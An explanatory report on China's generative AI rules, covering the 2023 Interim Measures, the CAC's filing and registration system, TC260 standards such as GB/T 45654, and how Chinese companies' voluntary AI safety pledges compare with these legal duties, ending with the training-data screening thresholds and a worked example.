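# China's generative AI security rules and the safety pledges of Chinese AI companies

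## The institutions and documents involved

China regulates generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, mainly through rules for services open to the public. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them with six other central government bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*. Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China must screen their training data, test what their models produce and file the services with the CAC.

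In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments (the 2024 Commitments). The signatories include the developer DeepSeek (Singer 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*) and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). An expanded version, the 2025 Commitments Framework, came out in Shanghai in July 2025.

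The signatories promised to test their models, and the rules already required them to test their models' output. The pledge may still add something new, because a company could test for different dangers than the regulator does, test at an earlier stage, or include models that are never released to the public, which the Interim Measures don't cover. Or it may only restate a legal duty in softer words. Singer reads the 2024 Commitments as a sign that Chinese developers are converging with the mostly Western companies that had made similar promises, the Seoul Commitments, in May 2024. That reading is much weaker if the Chinese companies promised only what their own regulators already required.

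### The regulator and its standards committee

The CAC makes and applies the rules, and a standards committee, TC260, supplies the technical detail. The pledges come instead from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), its think tank and an industry alliance under the ministry's guidance.

The CAC grew out of an office the government set up in 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online news, content and propaganda. DigiChina, in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), traces how this office came directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee while still issuing rules, licences and fines in the name of the state. The official phrase for this arrangement is "a single institution with two nameplates". Between 2016 and 2021, new laws widened the CAC's remit from online content to cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and in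 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for violating those laws.

These origins help explain the main purpose of the AI rules. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the early priority of Chinese policymakers as "content security", which means keeping AI output from undermining the information environment the Party manages. They write that the same concern lay behind the 2023 rules on generative AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, likewise call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs in a supplementary role.

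The CAC regulates one technology at a time. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists separate measures for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content, among others. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures*, the CAC and four other authorities adopted measures for anthropomorphic AI (services that interact with users in a humanlike way) in April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July.

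TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, places it under the Standardization Administration of China, the state body for standards, and says it coordinates closely with the CAC. Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. Cory is right about the formal structure, since the committee's full name includes the Standardization Administration, but Sheehan and Singer's description seems close to the working relationship. By Cory's account, TC260 translates CAC policy into technical standards, which the CAC then enforces.

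Some of the companies that made safety pledges also helped to write the detailed requirements. The current standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Its preface lists about forty drafting organisations: universities, state laboratories, a research institute of the police ministry and many companies. The companies include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. All four, or their parent companies, also signed the 2024 Commitments.

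TC260 also publishes a looser document, the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Governance Framework), which lists AI risks and countermeasures for them. The first version was TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second version, released a year later, refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the third version, which TC260 prepared with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance.

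### The industry ministry and its alliance

MIIT, the ministry responsible for industrial development, was one of the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures, so the split between the two groups is a matter of who leads. MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the 2024 Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that Singer describes as guided by MIIT, led the effort.

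The alliance is older than the current wave of generative AI. A group of institutions led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, founded it in October 2017 to bring together local governments, universities and companies, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also found that the state sometimes uses the alliance to "pick winners" by choosing which companies will receive subsidies. A company that hopes for subsidies may therefore have reasons to sign the alliance's pledges that have little to do with their content.

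CAICT and the alliance are hard to tell apart in practice, because CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. Both roles are given in CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), CAICT's notice of the 2025 Commitments Framework, which includes the full text in Chinese and English. The notice does not mention the CAC. CAICT also tests models. Singer and colleagues describe evaluations by CAICT and two other institutes that test for outputs ranging from content the government considers harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though they say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

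The ministry's main concern is growth. At the alliance's plenary meeting in Wuhan in April 2026, an MIIT official gave the keynote and set out five priorities, with manufacturing as the main field, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. MIIT also has its own AI standards committee, separate from TC260. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) dates the committee to December 2024, the month of the first pledges.

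The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) also appears on the 2025 document. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and CAICT, that launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It mainly represents China in international discussions.

### From law to voluntary pledge

These bodies issue documents of very different legal force. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

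| Instrument | Who makes it | Is it binding? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and the CAC | Yes | Interim Measures |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Yes | Standard on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration, from a committee's draft | Not by itself | GB/T 45654 |
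| Technical document | TC260 | Not by itself | TC260-003 |
| Voluntary pledge | Industry bodies and companies | No | 2024 Commitments |

China has no single law on AI, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes, so the specific duties start one level below national laws, in departmental rules, which bind companies under the Legislation Law. DigiChina questioned whether the CAC, as a Party body, issues departmental rules at all, because some legislation refers to "CAC provisions" instead of using the usual term. This matters little in practice for the Interim Measures, because six other regulators also signed them.

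The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) distinguishes between mandatory and recommended national standards. Companies must implement mandatory standards, and nobody may sell a product or provide a service that falls short of one. The state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended standards. The letter T in GB/T 45654 marks it as recommended, so companies are not formally required to follow it.

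In practice, a company that offers a chatbot to the public would find it hard to disregard a recommended standard. The law requires companies to announce which standards they follow, including recommended ones, and makes them civilly liable if their services don't meet the standards they have announced. For AI services, the filing procedure is the more important reason. The introduction to GB/T 45654 describes the standard as support for filing, registration, testing and evaluation. Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025), lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, write in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the authorities use the generative AI security standards as references when they interpret and enforce the regulations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the filing and registration process to a licensing regime. If a company needs the regulator's acceptance to launch, and the regulator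 uses the standard to judge the application, the standard has more force in practice than its "recommended" status suggests.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

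Technical documents rank lower still, because the committee publishes them on its own authority. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003, is labeled "technical documentation" on its cover. SESEC describes it as a supporting document for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, so despite its low rank, it set out how to pass an assessment that a binding rule required. GB/T 45654 grew out of it and moved the requirements up one rank.

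Other TC260 documents have no such role. TC260-005, a May 2026 guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications, is a general reference for companies, and SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* notes that it creates no new rules. The Governance Framework is not binding either, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into technical standards and regulation faster than the United States would with a comparable document. As a precedent, they cite TC260's draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, which it circulated four months after the first version.

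Voluntary pledges have no legal force. Singer argues that the 2024 Commitments still matter because MIIT backs them and Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. That is plausible, but it is a claim about political pressure rather than legal obligation.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which appears in the titles of nearly all these documents, means both "safety" and "security". English writers on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen failures and "security" for deliberate attack or misuse. The Chinese drafters' own English title for GB/T 45654 uses "security", according to a note in the CSET translation. The translators chose "safety" in most places because they judged that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

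Official translations are also inconsistent. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of its Governance Framework, but its standard on generative AI uses "security". In 2025, CAICT translated the single Chinese word as "security and safety".

*Anquan* means being free from danger, without specifying what the danger is or who is exposed to it. Chinese officials interpret the term broadly. Cory quotes Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, as saying that cybersecurity influences the security of politics, the economy, culture, society and the military. On this view, a chatbot that criticises the Party is a security problem, as is a stolen database or a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. In the introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard on training data, the translators observe that the draft's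 notion of safety and security includes people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) applies the term even more broadly, to risks ranging from invented facts and illegal output to automated cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control.

A company that promises *anquan* testing could mean the checks for political content that it already runs for the CAC, or it could mean tests for knowledge of biological weapons. English readers of "AI Safety Commitments" will probably assume the second. Shared wording is therefore a poor guide to how the pledges compare with the rules, and one has to read the details of each text to learn which dangers a company has promised to look for.

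### Timeline

| Date of issue | Document | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Interim Measures | Library of Congress |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260-003 | TC260 |
| May 2024 | Draft of GB/T 45654 | CSET |
| May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | Singer |
| 9 September 2024 | Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 |
| December 2024 | 2024 Commitments | Singer |
| January 2025 | Draft plan for AI safety standards | Sheehan and Singer |
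| 25 April 2025 | GB/T 45654 (in effect from 1 November 2025) | State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China |
| 26 July 2025 | 2025 Commitments Framework | CnAISDA |
| 15 September 2025 | Governance Framework 2.0 | SESEC |
| 10 April 2026 | Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI | Digital Policy Alert |
| 19 May 2026 | TC260-005 | SESEC |
| 14 September 2026 | Governance Framework 3.0 | Xinhua |

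## The 2023 Interim Measures and the filing system

The Interim Measures place most of their duties on "providers". Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service (translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). This includes services offered through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Article 2 limits the rules to services for the public in mainland China. The rules don't cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use generative AI themselves but don't offer it to that public.

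All providers must follow the rules on content, training data and the treatment of users. Article 17 adds a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot and image generator that is open to the public, although the phrase sounds like a description of news sites and social networks.

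### What every provider must do

Article 4 sets content rules for both providers and users of generative AI. They must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that other laws prohibit, such as incitement to overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The article also requires respect for intellectual property, privacy and reputation, and effective measures against discrimination, starting with algorithm design and the choice of training data. Providers must take steps to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate, though the article sets no level of accuracy.

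Articles 7 and 8 cover development. Providers must take their data and base models from lawful sources, and they need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information. They must also work to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. Providers that use human labelers must give them clear rules, train them and spot-check their work. TC260's standards set numerical limits for some of these general duties.

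A developer that plans a Chinese launch has good reason to follow the data rules in these two articles from the start of training. The rules don't apply to a model while it stays in the laboratory, but a company that later offers it to the public has to account for how it collected and labelled the data. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes in the explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that companies must document in their filing how they comply with the Interim Measures.

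Other duties begin when the service opens. Article 10 requires the provider to disclose the service's intended users and uses, and to keep minors from becoming addicted to it or relying on it too much. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service, keep the records, and report the violations. Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of the generated content, a heavier responsibility than a platform has for hosting what other people write.

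Article 19 requires all providers, including those that don't have to file, to cooperate with inspections. They must explain where their training data comes from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and give officials technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

Article 17 mentions a security assessment and algorithm filing. It doesn't mention service filing, the more demanding procedure that companies now go through, or registration, the lighter version for applications built on someone else's model. Algorithm filing, service filing and registration are easy to confuse, partly because Chinese lawyers and officials call both kinds of filing *bei'an* (备案).

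Algorithm filing, the oldest of the filing requirements, began in March 2022 with the rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, infers from this deadline that the government intended a simple registration, with no approval before launch. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the rules on synthetic media extended the duty in January 2023 to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and again as a technical supplier to business customers.

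The company files its algorithm on a CAC website, where it enters details about itself, the algorithm and the products that use it. *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, says the whole process takes up to 40 working days. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise called it largely a formality.

Service filing developed alongside algorithm filing after the Interim Measures took effect, and those lawyers found it much harder. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The company applies through the provincial office of the CAC, and the central CAC makes the final decision. A generative AI product normally needs both filings, which *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers at Fangda Partners, calls "dual filing".

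Registration is for applications that call a filed model directly, through an API or in some other way. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, says companies using this route don't have to submit a security assessment report. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a filing guide by Cui, Fan and other Chinese practitioners, advises that a company that fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on its own data, must go through full service filing instead. The filing guide draws on official notices up to December 2025.

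| | Algorithm filing | Service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Providers and technical suppliers of covered algorithms | Providers of public services with their own or a modified model | Providers whose application calls a filed model unchanged |
| Where to apply | CAC's online system | Provincial CAC office, then central CAC | Local CAC office |
| Assessment papers | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full security assessment report | No security assessment report |
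| Official review | Largely a formality | Documents and tests of the model | Documents and a local test |
| Result | Algorithm filing number | Service filing number | Launch number |

### How a company files a service

A company first contacts the CAC office in its province, and the opening steps vary by province. According to Cui and colleagues, Beijing's office emails a questionnaire, puts the company in a queue and then calls it in for an on-site test. The company gets the filing form only if the model passes. Guangdong also runs a preliminary on-site test, and the guide advises sending two or three people who know the product, the algorithms and the compliance work.

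The company then assesses itself. It checks its training data, samples what the model generates, and measures how often the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer. It may bring in an outside firm to help. Under TC260-003, three responsible people at the company sign the self-assessment report, so that named managers are accountable for its contents.

The complete application contains the form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provinces can ask for more. Guangdong requires at least 10,000 keywords and test questions on 31 types of risk, and recommends updating the questions every month. Cui and colleagues warn against vague reports and against misstating data sources, which the authorities may treat as false filing.

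The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If it finds problems, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and submits again. If the office is satisfied, it passes the application to the central CAC. The CAC has experts examine the application in more depth, asks the industry ministry and the police for their views, and tests the model again. It then issues a number and adds the service to its public list. The company must show the model's name and number prominently in its product or on the product's details page.

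Filing doesn't end a company's duties. Article 17 also covers changes to a filing, and TC260-003 calls for a new assessment after an important update. Cui and colleagues count a failure to report a major change as a form of false filing. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists only one changed filing alongside 133 new ones for September and October 2026. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that. This is probably because most updates don't count as major, or because companies repeat the assessment internally without amending the filing.

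### The regulator's tests

The CAC has not published its own test questions. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that content security is the main concern. Some lawyers said that the CAC gives the testing to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The sources disagreed on whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork. The later guides from Guangzhou and from Cui and colleagues both describe provincial tests, so this part of the procedure seems to have become more settled since 2024.

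The test accounts give the best clue to how officials work. Guangdong asks for ten accounts with the normal safety filters and ten with no filtering, and Guangzhou also asks for both kinds in its guide. Officials can therefore see both the model's unfiltered output and what ordinary users see. A company would have trouble using a strict keyword filter to hide a model's unsafe output.

Beijing's government said in February 2026 that the city's average filing time had dropped from four months to two after it introduced one-to-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This average covers only Beijing, which has a lot of experience with filing and had 216 filed services by then, more than any other place. The figure may also leave out much of the preparation. Cui and colleagues allow about five months before submission: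 one for organising data, two for training and two for adjusting and testing the model.

### Is filing a licence?

Scholars disagree about whether to call this system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted by Bit Wise, reports that lawyers have observed that many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators have treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they are satisfied with the model.

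The evidence supports Sheehan on service filing. Officials test the model before launch, they can make the company retrain it several times, and the company gets its filing number only at the end. Zhang's description better fits registration, where the company builds on a model that has already been through service filing.

Service filing still differs from an ordinary licence because no applicant formally fails. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again, which can go on for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can calculate how many applicants give up. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. The rest were not necessarily refused, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to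 offer them to the public.

### Why companies follow recommended standards

Article 17 requires companies to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", without naming any. TC260-003 filled this gap. It isn't binding by itself, but it states that it contains the basic requirements providers "must follow". It also tells companies to use its assessment method when they file and to submit the resulting report.

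*厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, a policy paper by Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, takes the more cautious view that TC260-003 is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. The name Jia Kai also appears on the list of TC260-003's main drafters. The cautious view seems legally right, since a committee can't create a binding duty by writing "must". But the provincial offices do use the document. Guangdong wants test questions to cover 31 types of risk, the same number as in TC260-003's list, and Cui and colleagues tell companies to base their assessment report on the document.

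GB/T 45654 has softer wording than TC260-003 in some respects. It only "supports" filing, and it puts its assessment methods in an appendix marked "for reference", whereas TC260-003 had a full chapter of assessment requirements. A company could in theory argue that it had met Article 17 with a different method, but it would have to persuade the office that reviews its filing.

TC260-003 requires a provider that builds on another company's base model to choose one that has been filed. Cui and colleagues list using an unfiled foreign open-source model among the common reasons for trouble, and advise companies to ask suppliers for proof of compliance.

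Companies also have a financial reason to file, because many local governments pay those that complete the procedure or make it a condition for other subsidies. Cui and colleagues found that Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to 5 million yuan per company for filings and registrations, and that the city of Jiaxing pays 1 million yuan for a filed model.

### Changes in the law up to 2026

The main duties have changed little since 2023. On 28 October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws the Interim Measures are based on, and added an article on AI. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China points out that the article is in a chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the government will do.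 The article gives AI developers no new binding duties.

The filing system has expanded to new products. In July 2026 the CAC listed seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence (Yicai, *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息*, 2026). Foreign companies including Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo had already filed assistants. The list for September and October 2026 includes a service designed for humanlike interaction, a type that has had its own rules since July.

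A general AI law may follow. In July 2026 the state planning agency spoke of speeding up the legislation, according to the law firm Merits & Tree in *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services and registration for 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Earlier totals appear in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

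| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Filing was already routine when the first companies signed safety pledges in December 2024. From the end of June to the end of October 2026, registrations rose by about 60% and filings by 26%, which suggests that more companies are building on models that others have already taken through the full procedure. The totals count services, so one company can appear many times.

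### Penalties and enforcement

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Where these laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The police and prosecutors deal with conduct that is also an offence under public security or criminal law.

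App stores began to act before the Interim Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao (2023), also of Han Kun, report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023 a leading store announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed in China and cited the synthetic media rules.

The clearest cases of action against unfiled services come from 2025. Cui and colleagues report that officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to comply. In Zhejiang, a face-swapping app was removed from app stores because its operator had not done a security assessment. Shanghai's regulator opened its first penalty cases under the Interim Measures, against three websites that had taken down their generative AI functions on its orders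 and then restored them without an assessment. These cases follow the sequence in Article 21, under which regulators first give providers a chance to correct the problem and then penalize those who refuse. Cui and colleagues don't mention a fine in any of them.

National campaigns produce much larger numbers, but they cover many other offences. By June 2025 regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign that also targeted deepfakes and missing labels, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists unregistered services as one of the campaign's six targets in Shanghai, alongside others such as voice cloning and tools that undress people in photos.

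The 2026 campaign also checked whether large models had complied with registration rules, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reported that the authorities had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products by early July. That total doesn't separate missing filings from illegal content and other violations, so it doesn't show how many services were unfiled.

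### Four cases at the edge of the rules

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures don't cover an unreleased model, however capable, because the developer has not offered it to the public. Testing can bring a model under the Measures before its official release. Cui and colleagues warn that companies often believe a trial version doesn't count as a public service, although the rules contain no exception for trials. In their view, it depends on whether the testers are members of the general public. By this reasoning, an open beta needs filing and a trial among the developer's own staff doesn't, while a trial for a large invited group may or may not need it.

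Article 2 clearly exempts companies that only develop generative AI or use it internally, so a bank can give its own employees an assistant without filing it. The rules are less clear when a developer sells the same assistant to other companies. Access through an API counts as providing a service, but the rules apply only to services for "the public", a term that the Interim Measures don't define. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret the term fairly broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers, so a developer takes a risk by assuming that all sales to businesses are exempt.

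The rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run it. The Interim Measures don't mention this case. According to AI Safety in China, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts writing in *Science* interpret the country's rules as exempting the open-sourcing of models, because the rules regulate those who provide AI services and a developer who only publishes a file doesn't run a service. The group knows the system well, and two of its members, Zhang Linghan and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, share their names with drafters of GB/T 45654. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which employs another member, publish open weights and benefit from this interpretation.

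A regulator could take a stricter view by stretching Article 22, which includes services provided through APIs "and other means", to cover downloads. The filing of Apple Intelligence also shows that running a model on the user's own device doesn't by itself exempt a service. But Apple offers its users a finished product, while someone who publishes weights may have no further contact with the people who download them. The better reading therefore seems to be that publishing weights alone is exempt, though no regulator has confirmed this in the text of the rules.

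A company that uses released weights to offer a service to the public must file. If the base model comes from another developer, that model should also be a filed one under TC260-003. Developers who want Chinese companies to use their weights therefore have a commercial reason to file even if the law doesn't require them to. Most large Chinese developers also run their own chatbots, which need filing in any case.

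Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so a service sold only abroad is exempt. The Chinese term for this territory, *jingnei* (境内), excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to the translators of TC260-003, so a service offered only in Hong Kong is exempt too. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for their filing at home. A service loses the exemption if people in the mainland can use it, and Article 20 lets the CAC have services from outside the mainland blocked when they don't meet Chinese rules. A company that offers a model abroad and also in an app at home must still file the app.

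## Screening training data

Corpus screening means checking the data a model will learn from and removing content that the rules prohibit. A model that hasn't learned from prohibited content should be less likely to produce it, an idea Chinese industry analysts call "safe in, safe out", according to Bit Wise. The Interim Measures require lawful sources and better data but give no figures. TC260 set figures in TC260-003 and kept most of them in GB/T 45654. A companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025), adds detail on training data and took effect on the same day as GB/T 45654.

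### From source to training set

Under GB/T 45654, a company checks each source of training data before and after collecting from it. A source is a domain name, a data supplier, an open-source dataset or something similar. Before collecting, the company takes a random sample of the source's content and works out what share is "illegal and unhealthy information". If the share is above 5%, the company must not collect data from that source. Otherwise, it collects the data and samples it again, and it must not train on the data if the share now exceeds 5%. The second check can catch a source that has changed since the first check, or a first sample that understated the share.

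A whole open-source dataset can count as one source, so a website that would fail screening on its own may be included in the training data as a small part of a larger, cleaner dataset.

The company then filters all the data it has kept by searching for keywords, running classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and having people check samples. TC260-003 calls for the removal of all illegal and unhealthy information, although the final audits allow a small amount to remain.

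The finished training set goes through two audits. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of these must contain none of the listed risks. Software checks at least 10% of the whole training set, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass. The threshold for software is probably higher because software misses some content that human readers would catch. The software audit is also easier to pass and less informative than the manual one, because a company can run it with the same keywords and classifiers it used for filtering, which will find little that they haven't already removed.

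Neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654 defines how long an item is, so two companies with identical data could report very different pass rates. If a company counts a book as one item, a single prohibited paragraph makes the book fail, whereas if it counts each paragraph separately, the same book may contain one bad item in several thousand.

A training set that passes screening can still contain a lot of prohibited content. If 4% of a set of one billion documents is prohibited, that is 40 million documents. This is one reason companies also have to test what the model produces.

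### The 31 risks

TC260-003 takes the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" from China's general rules on online content, which list 11 types of illegal information and 9 types of unhealthy information. For AI training, companies are to focus on TC260-003's own list of risks, which GB/T 45654 repeats almost word for word.

| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the nation's image; separatism or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence or pornography; false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
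| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other commercial violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breach of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
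| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that isn't grossly wrong but is unreliable and doesn't help the user |

Only the 29 risks in the first four groups count when a company checks a source against the 5% limit. In TC260-003, the pass rate in the final audits covers all 31 risks. The other two concern services such as medical information and psychological counselling, where a wrong or useless answer can do harm even if it breaks no content rule.

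All the risks have the same weight. An item that calls for overthrowing the state and one that insults people from a certain region each count as one failure, so in principle all of the remaining 4% could be political content.

The commercial group is the hardest to apply because a reader often can't tell from a text whether the company has the right to use it. If every copyrighted page used without permission counted as a failure, much of the open web would probably exceed the 5% limit, so companies that train on web data presumably count only the clearer cases.

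### The keyword library

The keyword library is a list of words and phrases that software searches for. TC260-003 recommends at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. The list must cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, with a recommended minimum of 200 keywords for each of the eight political and related risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so a company can decide how to distribute the other 7,500. Weekly updates would let it add names and phrases that have recently become sensitive. Companies also use keywords after launch to check what users type.

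The keyword list doesn't have to cover commercial violations or violations of other people's rights. Bit Wise takes this as further evidence that the regulator cares most about political content. The exemption also has a practical reason, since a list of words can't show whether a photograph infringes copyright or a quotation defames someone. Companies need human readers or classifiers for those risks, and the classifiers have to cover all 31 risks.

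Keywords also produce false alarms, because a news report about a terrorist attack shares many words with a terrorist leaflet. The companion standard therefore calls for a library of ambiguous expressions alongside the keywords. It also requires separate tools for each language in the training data.

### An example with two sources

Suppose a company is considering two sources, a news archive and a discussion forum, each with one million items. Listed risks appear in 4.5% of the archive's items and 7% of the forum's.

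The company must reject the whole forum, losing 930,000 acceptable items along with the 70,000 bad ones. It can't keep the forum as a source by promising to filter the data later, because the first check comes before collection.

The archive is under the 5% limit, so the company may collect it. But if the company trained on the archive alone and removed nothing, the pass rate would be 95.5%, below the 96% required in the manual audit. A sample of 4,000 items would contain about 180 bad ones, but the audit allows only 160.

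To reach 96%, the company has to remove at least 5,209 of the archive's 45,000 bad items, or about 12%. The software audit is stricter if the software recognises every bad item, because the company would then have to remove at least 25,511 of them, or about 57%, to reach 98%.

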